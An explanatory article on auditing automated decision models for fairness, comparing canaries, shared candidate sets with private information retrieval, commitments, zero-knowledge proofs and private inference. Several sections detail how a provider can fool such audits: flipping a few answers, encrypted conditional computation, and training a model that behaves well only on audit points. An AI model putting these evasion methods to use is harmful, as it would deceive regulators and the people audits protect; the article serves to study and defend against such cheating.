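# Private inference for verifiable model audits: homomorphic encryption and hybrid protocols compared with shared candidate sets

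## Why would an auditor hide its test inputs from the company it tests?

In an algorithmic audit, an outsider feeds inputs to an automated decision system, records its decisions, and judges whether they meet some standard, for example that men and women get loans at similar rates. Legislators have begun to require such audits. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools.

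The provider is the company that owns and runs the model. The auditor is the outside party that tests it, such as a regulator, a consulting firm or perhaps a group of users, and the audit set is the set of inputs on which the auditor judges the model. Providers normally keep a model's weights secret. These are the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. The auditor therefore has only query access, which means it can submit inputs and see the model's decisions. Companies publish documentation about their systems, but outsiders cannot verify it, so Biswas and colleagues treat the pairs of questions and answers as the only evidence an auditor can trust.

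The provider produces the answers in an audit, so if it recognises a test, it can answer differently from the way it answers its customers. Researchers call this fairwashing when the aim is to look fair. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that runs a substitute model that complies with the law on the interface it built for auditors, while a discriminatory model serves the public. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) assumes a provider that leaves its deployed model unchanged and flips as many test answers as it needs to pass.

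### The Ad Library searches in Japan

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported a close real-world parallel on December 31, 2025, in a story that the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces. Meta runs a public database, the Ad Library, in which anyone can search the ads on Facebook and Instagram by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators, upset by the number of scam ads, used such searches as a simple test of how well Meta policed them, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. According to internal documents that Horwitz reviewed, Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users of the library searched most often to find scam ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent, to make the bad ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After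 a few months the team reported fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none for the last four days of the effort. Japan did not impose the verification rule, and Meta took the method to other countries.

Meta disputes this reading. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the clean-up was not misleading, because the deleted ads disappeared from the platforms as well as from the library. That does make the case milder than a falsified audit, since nobody returned a false answer. Godinot and colleagues, who open their paper with the story, also make a slightly stronger claim than Reuters did. They write that Meta monitored the regulators' own keywords, while Reuters wrote of Japanese Ad Library users in general. Still, the searches no longer measured what the regulators thought they did, because a regulator who saw clean results for a popular keyword could infer very little about scam ads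 under keywords that nobody had tried.

### How few answers a provider has to change

With a model in place of an ad database, one can calculate how cheap the trick is. Godinot and colleagues do so for the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions:

d = (share of group 1 that gets a positive decision) − (share of group 0 that gets one)

The auditor works with a tolerance ε and passes the model if the gap, ignoring its sign, is no larger than ε. Suppose a bank's model decides on 400 loan applications, with these invented results:

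| | Applications | Approvals | Refusals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 200 | 82 | 118 | 0.41 |
| Group 0 | 200 | 60 | 140 | 0.30 |

The gap is 0.41 − 0.30 = 0.11, so the model fails by 0.01 if the tolerance is 0.10. If the provider changes two of the 400 answers by reporting group 1 approvals as refusals, that group's rate drops to 80 out of 200, or 0.40. The gap then drops to 0.10, and the model passes.

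Altering one answer changes that group's rate by one divided by the group's size, so an alteration moves the gap most when it is in the smaller group. If the smaller group has size s, each alteration moves the gap by at most 1/s. Hiding a gap d that exceeds the tolerance ε therefore takes at least (d − ε) × s alterations, rounded up. In the loan example, that is 0.01 × 200 = 2. A provider that can see the inputs and guess who belongs to which group can usually hide the gap with this minimum number of alterations, as long as the smaller group has enough answers of the right kind to flip.

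The bound does not depend on the total number of queries, so an auditor who asks more questions gains only if the smaller group grows. If that group made up a tenth of the 400 applications, hiding an excess of 0.05 would take as few as two alterations, compared with ten in the balanced audit. Some of the figures that Godinot and colleagues computed on real datasets are even worse for the auditor. On HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts, a provider could hide half of a small gap between language groups by changing 7 of 18,225 answers. On COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records where their model had a much larger gap between racial groups (0.164), hiding half of the gap took changes to 39 of 1,389 answers.

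### Canaries

One countermeasure is to plant test inputs, called canaries, whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the model's answer differs, somebody has tampered with it. The known answer has to be the one the model gives ordinary users, which the auditor might collect beforehand through the provider's public service. Godinot and colleagues also allow labels from crowdworkers, which seems less reliable. Their own model for COMPAS was right only about two-thirds of the time, so an honest answer would often differ from a correct label and look like fraud.

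Setting that problem aside, they give the probability that at least one canary exposes the provider as

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here n is the number of inputs in the audit set and m is the number whose answers the provider falsified, so m/n is the chance that a given canary is among the falsified ones. The factor q is the chance that the provider cannot tell the canary from the other inputs. If the provider recognises a canary, it will answer it honestly and the canary will catch nothing. The chance that one canary catches the fraud is therefore qm/n, and the bracket is the chance that it does not. The auditor has k canaries, so raising the bracket to the power k gives the chance that all of them miss the fraud.

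In the loan example, with n = 400, m = 2, five canaries, and q = 0.8 (the value Godinot and colleagues use in their illustration), qm/n is 0.004. The auditor's chance of noticing anything is then 1 − 0.996^5, or about 2%. Fifty canaries raise it to about 18%. By this formula, a 95% chance would require roughly 750 canaries, nearly twice the number of inputs in the audit, and an auditor who knew that many true answers would hardly need the audit.

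The auditor should therefore try to raise m, the number of answers the provider must falsify, and this is the main argument for hiding the audit set. If the provider had to falsify 40 answers instead of 2, five canaries would expose it about a third of the time and fifty would do so 98% of the time. The provider needs to alter only two answers because it knows exactly which 400 will count. Without that knowledge, it must either falsify many more answers or accept the risk that the audit goes against it.

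### What the secrecy is for

Auditors have other reasons to hide test inputs from a provider, and not all of them require the same kind of secrecy.

If the aim is to stop the provider from tailoring its answers, the auditor only has to keep the inputs secret until the provider can no longer change those answers, and could then publish the whole audit set. How much protection this takes depends on whether the provider can spot an audit. Biswas and colleagues assume that it cannot, because the auditors' queries look like ordinary traffic. Godinot and colleagues assume that it can, because regulators typically declare their audits or companies detect them easily. The second assumption looks more realistic for an official audit with a dedicated interface and thousands of queries. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses auditors who check a provider's answers against their own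 labelled data, and concludes that this prior knowledge must stay private too.

An auditor that wants to reuse a test set has to keep it secret for as long as it goes on using it. A good test set takes money and expertise to build, and a provider that has seen the questions can train its next model on them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of published model evaluations which found that 42% of the papers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by querying them, in total about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks. Those models are long out of date, but test data can still leak in the same way. Even a well-meaning provider finds it hard to pick test questions out of its logs and keep them out of training.

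The need to hide personal data does not expire. Realistic inputs for a medical or hiring model are patient records and job applications, and data-protection law restricts who may see them, even if the recipient is honest. Biswas and colleagues designed a system in which several auditors pool only their counts of decisions, so they don't have to show each other their records. But each auditor still has to send its records to the provider, because they are the model's inputs.

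Some test inputs are also hazardous in themselves. An auditor checking whether a model would help someone build a weapon may have to write questions that contain information useful for building one. Each server log that stores those questions is another place they can leak from.

For reuse, personal data and hazardous content, it is no use to hide which inputs count if the provider can still read them all.

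### Commitments, proofs and two kinds of adversary

Even if the auditor hides the inputs perfectly, the provider can still run a fairer model for the whole audit, which it can do without reading the questions. The auditor also needs a way to hold the provider to a specific model, and cryptography offers one.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data so that their owner cannot change them later. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses a hash of the model's weights, which anyone holding the weights can compute by a public method. If the provider changes the weights, the hash changes, and nobody knows a practical way to find other weights with the same hash. A model whose weights a provider has fixed this way is a committed model. For an audit, the provider has to publish the commitment before it learns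 anything about the test. The commitment alone guarantees little, since the provider could publish the hash of one model and answer with another.

A zero-knowledge proof can close that gap. It shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here, the statement would be that the weights behind this fingerprint, applied to this input, give this output. South and colleagues built a system that generates such proofs for neural networks and several simpler kinds of model, so an outsider can check a claimed test score without seeing the weights, although the model's general architecture does leak. The same fingerprint can tie the audit to later use, because a customer with a suspicious answer can challenge the provider to prove that the committed model would produce it. However, the inputs are public in this scheme, so it protects the provider's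 weights but doesn't hide the auditor's tests.

The auditor can encrypt its test inputs, turning them into ciphertext that nobody can read without the key. Ordinary encryption protects an input on its way to the provider, but the provider must decrypt it to run the model. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on the ciphertext itself.

The guarantees these tools offer depend on how the other party may behave. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. Rajore and colleagues note that the most efficient systems for joint computation on private data typically assume semi-honest parties. That assumption may be adequate when the concern is that a provider will collect test questions or read patient records. In a fairness audit, the concern is that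 the provider will falsify its answers, and assuming that it follows the protocol rules out that risk without preventing it.

Godinot and colleagues consider two ways to hide an audit set from a malicious provider. Their system, R2esPIR, uses a shared candidate set. The auditor and provider agree on a list of inputs larger than the audit set, the provider answers all of them, and the auditor secretly retrieves the answers to the inputs it has chosen. The other way is private inference on a committed model, in which the provider runs the model on inputs it cannot read and the auditor can verify that the committed model was used. They call private inference the stronger alternative because nobody would have to list the possible test inputs in advance. They chose the candidate set as a "pragmatic compromise" because running a model on encrypted inputs takes far more computation and communication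 and often requires changes to the model, and verifying the result adds further overhead.

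## What does a shared candidate set prevent, and what does it leave open?

In the loan example, two false answers were enough because the provider knew which 400 applications the auditor would count. R2esPIR, the protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose, takes that knowledge away in four steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a candidate set C. Either side can propose it, for example from a large public dataset or from the company's own records, and the other can ask for additions and deletions.
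2. The provider runs its model on every input in C, stores the decisions in a table, and sends the auditor a short digest of that table.
3. The auditor secretly draws the audit set S from C, includes its canaries, and fetches only those decisions, without revealing which ones they are.
4. The auditor computes the demographic parity gap on S and passes or fails the model.

The auditor draws S uniformly at random. A random sample should resemble C, and a provider is more likely to accept one than a hand-picked selection that might look designed to make it fail. The provider runs the model as usual, without modifying it.

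### Fetching a decision in secret

The third step uses private information retrieval (PIR), which fetches one entry of a database without the server learning which entry. Suppose the table holds four decisions, 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the fourth. The auditor writes a one-hot vector, (0, 0, 0, 1), with a 1 only in the fourth position. Multiplying each decision by the matching number in the vector and adding the results gives 1×0 + 0×0 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 1, the fourth decision. If the auditor encrypts the vector in a way that still allows multiplication and addition, the provider can compute this sum without knowing where the 1 is.

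*One Server for the Price of Two* (Henzinger, Hong and colleagues, 2023) does this with the cryptographer Oded Regev's encryption scheme. In a small example, all arithmetic is modulo 1,000, so only the last three digits count, and the auditor's secret key is 7. For each position, the auditor multiplies a public random number by 7 and adds a small random error. It also adds 100 at the position it wants.

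| Position | Provider's decision | Auditor's vector | Public number | What the auditor sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 123 | 123×7 + 1 → 862 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 458 | 458×7 − 2 → 204 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 291 | 291×7 + 0 → 37 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 874 | 874×7 + 1 + 100 → 219 |

The provider adds the numbers it received at the positions where its decision is 1, which gives 862 + 219 → 81. It also adds the public numbers at those positions, which gives 123 + 874 = 997. The auditor multiplies 997 by its key to get 979 and subtracts that from 81. The result is 102, which rounds to 100, so the decision was 1. If the decision had been 0, the result would have been close to 0.

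A real key has about a thousand secret numbers instead of one. As far as anyone knows, the small errors then make it infeasible to recover the key or to tell which position carries the extra amount. Real tables are square, and one query fetches a whole column. The total of the public numbers, 997 in the example, doesn't depend on what the auditor wants, so the provider can compute it once and send it as a "hint" before any query. This makes each query fast, about a millisecond on the smallest table that Godinot and colleagues timed.

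### The digest fixes the decisions

Ordinary PIR assumes the server answers honestly from one database. A malicious provider could change the table between queries. It could also corrupt a few entries and watch whether the auditor complains, which would reveal something about the entries the auditor requested. *VeriSimplePIR* (de Castro and Lee, 2024) blocks both attacks, and R2esPIR uses it.

They turn the hint into a commitment. In the four-entry example, no other set of yes-or-no decisions gives a total of 997, so a provider that has sent 997 cannot later claim a different table. At real sizes, other tables share the same hint, but finding one requires solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

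The auditor then has to check that each answer comes from that table. Before the first query, it picks random groups of rows and learns each group's column totals, while encryption hides the groups from the provider. It compares every later answer with these totals. A wrong answer passes the check for any one group at most half the time, so with 40 groups it passes them all less than once in a trillion attempts. The auditor can reuse the groups until an answer fails. A failure may reveal something about the groups, so the auditor must then choose new ones and repeat the preparation.

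*Can Verifiable PIR Match the Online Efficiency of SimplePIR?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier verifiable schemes mostly showed that an answer came from some database, so a server could still swap databases during the query phase. The paper also describes a successor to VeriSimplePIR whose server does no more work per query than in the unverified scheme. A bigger problem for audits built on these tools is that the usual security properties of verifiable PIR can fail when it runs repeatedly or alongside other protocols, as *Single-Server Verifiable PIR with Updates and Universally Composable Security* (Guskind, Hamlin and colleagues, 2026) shows. That paper offers a stronger security definition and a version of VeriSimplePIR that meets it.

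Even with perfect PIR, the commitment covers only the table. The provider can fill the table with false decisions, or with real decisions from a different model, and every later check will succeed because the auditor receives exactly what the provider entered. R2esPIR relies on the canaries to detect this.

### What the auditor can see

Godinot and colleagues also promise the provider that the auditor learns only the decisions on S. PIR doesn't guarantee this. *The Capacity of Symmetric Private Information Retrieval* (2016) explains that the original formulation protects only the user, and that hiding entries the user didn't request requires a separate variant, symmetric PIR. De Castro and Lee do not try to hide the table from the client. In both their system and the one by Henzinger and colleagues, a single query lets the client decrypt a whole column.

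For tables of the size used in these audits, the hint alone seems to be enough for the auditor to recover the whole table. HateDay, the largest of the three datasets that Godinot and colleagues tested, has a candidate set of 36,450 posts. Even with one decision per cell, a square table would have only about 191 columns. For each row, the hint contains around a thousand exact sums of the row's entries, with publicly known weights. The auditor would therefore have around a thousand equations for 191 unknowns and could solve them with ordinary algebra.

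This does not harm the audit, but it would disappoint a provider that agreed to R2esPIR to limit what it disclosed. It also makes the purpose of the PIR unclear. All 36,450 decisions would fit in less than 5 KiB, far less than the traffic of the 18,225 queries needed to fetch half of them. If the provider sent the whole table instead, it would still have to finalize its answers before the verdict and would still not know which of them the auditor meant to count.

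### How much harder cheating becomes

With S hidden, the provider has to make C fair enough that a random sample from it will probably pass. Godinot and colleagues calculate how fair that is. By chance, a group's approval rate in S will differ a little from its rate in C. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such differences, limits the probability that a rate based on s answers is off by t or more to 2·exp(−2st²). The gap depends on two rates, so they allow an error of γ/2 in each and add the two probabilities. The gap on S then differs from the gap on C by γ or more with a probability of at most 4·exp(−γ²·n_min/2), where n_min is the size of the smaller group in S. They set this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the provider is willing to take, which gives

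γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)

A provider that brings the gap on C down to ε − γ will therefore pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If d is now the original gap on C and N_min the size of the smaller group in C, reaching that target takes at least

m = (d − ε + γ) × N_min

alterations, rounded up. This is their Theorem 1. They present it as proof that the provider must falsify many more answers, but it proves less than that. It gives a target that is sufficient for passing, and the number of alterations needed to reach that target. A provider that falls short of the target may still pass, perhaps with nearly the same probability, because Hoeffding's inequality is a cautious bound.

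The risk of getting caught depends on the share of answers that the provider alters, not the number, because a canary exposes the provider only if the canary's own answer is false. In the loan example, the gap is 0.11 and the tolerance is 0.10. If the 400 applications are hidden among 2,000, half from each group, the provider has to alter 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 answers instead of 2, leaving γ aside. Since 10 out of 2,000 is the same share as 2 out of 400, a canary is no more likely to be among the altered answers. The size of C cancels out whenever the groups have the same shares in C as in S. Godinot and colleagues recommend a large candidate set, but beyond a certain point, enlarging it adds very little to detection.

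The real gain comes from γ. In the loan example, if the provider wants a 95% chance of passing, γ is 0.21. That exceeds the tolerance, so the target ε − γ is negative and no provider can reach it, but the provider doesn't need to. A normal approximation suggests that cutting the gap to about 0.03 would give it the 95% chance, which would require altering about 80 answers, or 4% of the total. Five canaries would then expose the provider about 15% of the time, compared with 2% when it knew the audit set, and fifty would do so about 80% of the time, compared with 18%. This improvement is substantial, although it comes from chance in the draw.

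Sampling luck also affects honest providers. By the same approximation, a model with a gap of 0.08 on C, which is within the tolerance, would fail this audit nearly a third of the time. The untouched model, with a gap of 0.11, would pass about 41% of the time. In an ordinary audit, only honest providers face this uncertainty, because a cheating provider can adjust its answers to the exact sample. When S is hidden, cheating providers face it too. An auditor can reduce the error rate by drawing a larger sample, but this also makes γ smaller and cheating easier.

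### The experiments

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three real datasets: COMPAS, HateDay, and CCD, which records whether credit-card customers defaulted. For each, they trained a model based on decision trees, measured its gap between groups on a candidate set, and took half of that set as the audit set. They assumed that the provider wants to hide half of its gap, so ε is d/2, and accepts a 20% risk of failing. They then calculated the detection rates by putting the resulting numbers of alterations into the canary formula. They did not test these rates in an audit against a cheating provider.

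The table gives their results for 50 canaries, first with an audit set the provider knows and then with a hidden one. It also includes γ, which they do not report for these cases but which follows from their formula and group sizes.

| Dataset and groups | Gap d | Tolerance ε | Margin γ | Altered answers (known / hidden) | Detection (known / hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCD, gender | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.047 | 38 / 152 | 20.20% / 36.39% |
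| CCD, education | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.070 | 27 / 107 | 14.81% / 27.24% |
| CCD, marriage | 0.009 | 0.0045 | 0.044 | 14 / 56 | 7.97% / 15.31% |
| CCD, age | 0.027 | 0.0135 | 0.049 | 34 / 134 | 18.28% / 32.88% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 0.074 | 0.151 | 20 / 79 | 43.97% / 68.36% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 0.082 | 0.113 | 39 / 156 | 67.89% / 89.96% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.063 | 7 / 26 | 1.52% / 2.81% |

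Godinot and colleagues say the detection rate often roughly doubles. However, γ is larger than ε in all seven rows, so the provider cannot reach the target in Theorem 1 in any of them. They acknowledge that this happens in "some configurations", where they report a best effort in which the provider removes the entire gap on C. By this arithmetic, all seven rows are best-effort cases. Their appendix gives a tighter margin that accounts for S being a large part of C. With it, the margin for COMPAS by race drops to about 0.068, below its tolerance, but the other six margins stay above theirs.

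This explains the doubling. The experiment set the tolerance at half the gap, so a provider that knows the audit set removes only the other half. When the audit set is hidden, the provider removes the whole gap and so alters twice the share of answers. With a tolerance of nine-tenths of the gap, the share would have been ten times as large with a hidden set as with a known one. With a tolerance of one-tenth, there would have been hardly any difference.

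A less cautious provider would also be caught less often than the table suggests. In the COMPAS race case, by the normal approximation, it would need no more than about 94 alterations for an 80% chance of passing, compared with 156 in the table. Fifty canaries would catch that provider about 75% of the time. Hiding the audit set would then have raised detection from 68% to 75%, and the 90% in the table applies only to a provider that over-corrects.

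In HateDay, the smaller language group makes up only 8% of the posts, so the provider can remove the whole gap by altering 26 of the 36,450 answers. A 95% chance of detection would require more than 5,000 canaries. Godinot and colleagues recommend balancing the groups in the audit set, and balancing the canaries seems at least as well justified. With 25 of the 50 canaries in each group, the chance of detection in the hidden audit rises from 2.8% to about 16%, whichever group the provider tampers with. Even with a known audit set it would be about 9%, so in this case balancing the canaries helps more than hiding the audit set.

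### What stays open

The provider knows every input in C, so it can still adjust its answers over the whole set. It may also have a good way to spot the canaries. If the auditor collected the canaries' true answers through the provider's public service, the canaries are in the provider's logs, and the provider can search those logs for inputs in C.

Godinot and colleagues suggest making the provider label C in stages, starting with the smaller group. Once those answers are fixed, later tampering has to happen in the larger group, where each alteration moves the gap less. They warn that the order of the stages could give the provider information about the audit. The benefit is also limited because changing a group's approval rate by a given amount takes the same share of that group's answers whatever its size, so balanced canaries would catch the tampering about equally often in either group.

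A second weakness is that the model can behave differently on inputs outside C. A provider that helped choose the candidates could select mostly the kinds of applicants its model treats evenly. A public dataset avoids that, but it may be out of date or unlike the company's customers, and the model may have been trained on it. The auditor can ask for additions, but without access to the provider's real traffic it has little to compare C with.

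The auditor must also list its possible questions before it sees any answers. This is tolerable for a fixed set of loan applications. But an investigator who notices an odd refusal would normally change one detail of the application and ask again, and with R2esPIR this works only if the altered application is already in C. A chatbot accepts any text, so no list could come close to covering what an auditor might want to try. The provider also reads the whole list, so the protocol does not protect personal, hazardous or reusable test inputs.

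The choice of fairness measure is less of a restriction. Godinot and colleagues extend their theorem to equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who deserved a positive decision. They expect it to hold for other measures if the effect of changing a single answer can be bounded. Equal opportunity usually involves smaller groups, and the auditor needs to know who deserved a positive decision.

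### Why its designers still prefer it

With private inference on a committed model, the provider would have no candidate list to tailor its answers to. With every answer verified, the audit would also no longer depend on canaries or on a sample happening to include a false answer.

Godinot and colleagues set private inference aside mainly because it takes so much computation. To fetch one decision by private information retrieval (PIR), the provider multiplies a table by an encrypted vector once, while running a neural network on an encrypted input needs at least one such multiplication per layer. Homomorphic encryption also handles some operations between layers badly, so the provider may have to replace them with polynomials, store the model's numbers with less precision, or use a different kind of protocol for those steps. With a candidate set, the provider runs its existing model unencrypted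 on a few thousand extra inputs, which a regulator can reasonably demand today.

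## What must a private test of a committed model guarantee?

Cryptographers often specify what a protocol should achieve by imagining a third party that both sides trust completely. They write a description, called an ideal functionality, of what each side would give the third party, what the third party would compute, and what each side would get back. A real protocol, which has no third party, counts as secure if a cheater can gain nothing from it that they couldn't also gain in the imagined version.

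For an audit by private inference, the ideal would look like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights before it learns anything about the tests.
2. The provider gives the trusted party its weights, and the auditor gives it the audit set.
3. The trusted party checks the weights against the commitment. If they don't match, it stops and tells the auditor.
4. It runs the model on every input and gives the answers to the auditor alone.

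The provider learns only how many inputs there were. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) defines something very similar for a different purpose, letting a model owner estimate what a dataset is worth before buying it. Its trusted party checks the weights and inputs against commitments, stops if either fails to match, and sends the model's outputs only to the data owner.

A real protocol may provide some of this protection without the rest, so an auditor has to ask about each part separately:

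- Input privacy: the provider learns nothing about the audit set except its size.
- Correctness: every answer the auditor accepts is the committed model's answer to that input.
- Model privacy: the auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal.
- Safe aborts: the provider learns nothing from whether, or when, the audit breaks down.
- Identity: the model under test is the one that serves customers.

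The trusted party could not provide identity even in the ideal version, because it never sees what happens outside the audit.

### Why none of these follows from the others

Encryption stops the provider from reading an application, but the provider still chooses what to compute on it. Suppose each encrypted loan application contains a field g, which is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 0. Let f(x) be the real model's decision on application x, and h(x) the decision of a slightly more lenient model. The provider can compute

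g × f(x) + (1 − g) × h(x)

This applies the real model to group 1 and the lenient one to group 0 without the provider learning who belongs to which group. In the loan example, if the lenient model approves two more people in group 0, the gap falls from 0.11 to 0.10 and the audit passes. If the applications do not state the group, the provider may be able to use postcode as a proxy with nearly the same effect. The provider can no longer choose two particular answers to falsify, so it would have to aim for a gap slightly below the tolerance to be safe, but input privacy alone does not prevent this manipulation.

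The system by South and colleagues offers correctness without input privacy. The auditor gets true answers from the committed model, but the provider sees the patient records or test questions and can keep them.

Having both is easy if the provider gives up model privacy. The auditor downloads the weights, checks their hash against the commitment, and runs the model on its own computer. Rajore and colleagues include such local testing among their five ways to run a private benchmark, for models whose weights are already public. Most of the cryptography in a private audit is needed because the provider will not agree to this.

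Aborts can leak information to the provider even if the auditor never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose the provider adds a term to its encrypted computation that corrupts the answer only if the applicant belongs to group 1. If the auditor's check fails and the auditor complains, the provider learns that the applicant is in group 1. Each attempt reveals one bit, and the provider can test a different property of each application. This attack fails in the ideal version because the trusted party sends nothing back to the provider, which must decide whether to disrupt the audit without any information about the inputs. A real protocol can also prevent the attack if the outcome of each check depends only on what the provider did, not on the hidden input.

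A provider can also stop responding, and no two-party protocol can force it to finish. It has the most reason to do this if it learns the verdict before the auditor does, because it could then quit only the audits it was about to fail. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) requires that an audit that breaks down identify the party at fault, since otherwise a company could block audits without consequences. Protocols that do this are slow, so the paper proposes running a faster one first and switching only if it fails, with commitments to ensure that everyone enters the same data again. Wong and colleagues instead suggest that each side deposit money with an automated contract and lose it if they withhold the final message. For an official audit, the simplest remedy is probably to count an unfinished audit as failed, although somebody would still have to establish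 who broke it off.

### The model that customers get

Suppose the provider commits to a fair model, runs it on every encrypted test and proves that each answer came from it, but uses another model for its customers. Input privacy, correctness, model privacy and safe aborts all hold, yet the auditor learns nothing about the model customers use.

To close this gap, someone has to check live answers against the same commitment. In the system by South and colleagues, customers can demand a proof of a suspicious answer. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which an insurance company sends such a proof with every decision on a claim. These proofs are simpler than those a private audit needs, because the company has already seen the customer's claim, so there is no input to hide.

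Such proofs are still slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes around 15 minutes to prove one answer from a language model with 13 billion parameters. The paper's own alternative takes milliseconds. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of the computation and then opens a few that the customer picks at random. However, opening those values reveals some information about the model, and the paper's main security argument covers only cases where the provider substitutes a model that behaves very differently. A provider whose substitute treats one group slightly worse than the audited model did might well escape detection.

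The commitment also has to cover everything that turns an application into a decision. If it fixes only the weights of a model that produces a score, the provider can pass the audit with one cut-off and apply a stricter one to some customers, and every proof about the score would still be valid.

Even if the audited model is the deployed one, it may behave differently on the tests than elsewhere. Luck and colleagues show how a provider that has seen the audit data can train such a model before it commits. For an accuracy audit, the provider builds a training set from the audit points with their true labels. Around each point it adds neighbours that differ by a tiny amount in one feature, and labels them all "deny". A decision tree trained in the ordinary way on these data classifies every audit point correctly and denies nearly everything else. For a fairness audit, the provider labels the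 audit points at random, so that both groups seem to do equally well, and labels the neighbours by group. In one experiment, a model passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but scored less than 30% on fresh data from the same source.

Proofs about the computation cannot detect this, because the provider trains the model and answers honestly. Comparing the training data with the audit data does not help much, since the provider can make the two look statistically alike by adding more copies of the audit points. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable, in some cases because the papers left out details but suggested public test data. Their remedy is to keep the audit data independent of the model and its training data, which the auditor can ensure by drawing fresh data after the provider has committed.

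Input privacy could make that remedy less burdensome. Luck and colleagues warn against reusing a test set once the provider has learned much of it. If the provider learned only the verdict from the first audit, the auditor can reasonably use the same set on the provider's next model.

### A function the auditor doesn't know

Much of the research on computing with encrypted data addresses a different situation, called outsourced computation. A client with a weak computer sends its data to a powerful server to run a program, which the client usually knows. Anchuri and colleagues note that in any scheme for verifying computation, the two sides must agree on which function the server should compute.

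In an audit, the function is the provider's secret. The auditor typically knows the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) and has a commitment to the weights, but without the weights themselves it cannot recompute even one answer to check it. If the function were public, the provider would have to prove only that the ciphertext it returned is the result of applying that function to the ciphertext it received. For a secret model, it must prove, without revealing the weights, that it knows weights matching the commitment and that the returned ciphertext is the result of running the architecture with those weights on the auditor's ciphertext.

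The test must also protect both the tester's data and the provider's weights. Ordinary homomorphic encryption protects the data of whoever encrypts it, but unless the provider takes extra precautions, the ciphertext it returns may contain information about the weights as well as the answer. This would not matter to a client outsourcing a computation, because the client already knows the program.

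### What the answers reveal

Even in the ideal version, the auditor learns something about the model from its answers, and how much depends on the form of those answers. Suppose a bank scores applicants with a weighted sum of 20 features plus a constant. An auditor that receives exact scores for 21 well-chosen applicants can solve 21 equations for the 21 unknowns and recover the complete model. By contrast, yes-or-no decisions reveal at most one bit each.

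Even thousands of such decisions are far too few to recover the exact weights of a neural network, but a useful copy only has to behave like the original. Wong and colleagues cite experiments in which extracting a model typically took on the order of 10,000 queries, though the number must vary a great deal between models. On that basis, 400 loan decisions seem fairly harmless, but a provider might object to the 18,225 answers in the HateDay audit.

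Computing the statistic inside the protocol and revealing only the result protects the provider less if the auditor can run the test more than once, because comparing results can reveal the model's individual decisions. In the loan example, the gap for all 400 applications is 0.11. If the auditor left out one applicant from group 1 and ran the test again, a gap of about 0.107 would mean that the model had approved this applicant, and a gap of about 0.112 would mean that it had refused. The protocol therefore has to limit the number of runs, and preferably also set a minimum size for each group.

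In *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, Segal, Adi and colleagues (2020) describe a protocol that goes further, revealing only whether the model passed and a hash of its weights. They also mention a variant that needs less computation, in which the regulator also learns which inputs the model classified correctly and calculates the fairness measure itself. This variant is also more useful for an investigation, because an auditor that receives only a pass or fail result cannot look at the refusals, notice a pattern and follow it up. Such an auditor also has no individual answers to compare with its canaries, so it depends entirely on the cryptography being right.

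### How close existing designs come

In theory, the protocol by Segal and colleagues provides most of the guarantees on the list. The regulator and the provider run a secure computation, in which two parties exchange messages to calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data. The result is the pass-or-fail bit and the hash. If the model passes, the regulator signs the hash. When a customer later wants a decision, the customer and the provider run another secure computation, which returns the decision and a new hash of the weights used to make it. The customer accepts the decision only if the regulator's signature is valid for that hash, so the protocol ties the tested model to the deployed one.

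To pass, a model needs a measured gap d below the tolerance ε, and enough samples to make it unlikely that the small gap is due to luck. Segal and colleagues require at least

(2 / (ε − d)²) × ln(2GY/δ)

samples from each group, where G is the number of groups, Y the number of possible decisions, and δ the accepted risk of certifying an unfair model. For the loan audit, with a tolerance of 0.10 and a risk of 5%, this comes to more than 1,000 applications per group even if the measured gap is zero. The audit had 200. In their experiments with six datasets, a risk of 5% and tolerances from 0.05 to 0.10, three datasets yielded no model that passed at any tolerance, because the samples were too small or the gaps too large.

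The design allows for a provider that cheats in any way, but it assumes that the regulator and the customers are semi-honest, so model privacy depends on the regulator following the protocol. Segal and colleagues only sketch the security argument. They estimate that the hash takes about 48 logic gates (the elementary steps of such a computation) per bit of the weights, compared with 191 for running the model, so the hash would add about 25% to the computation.

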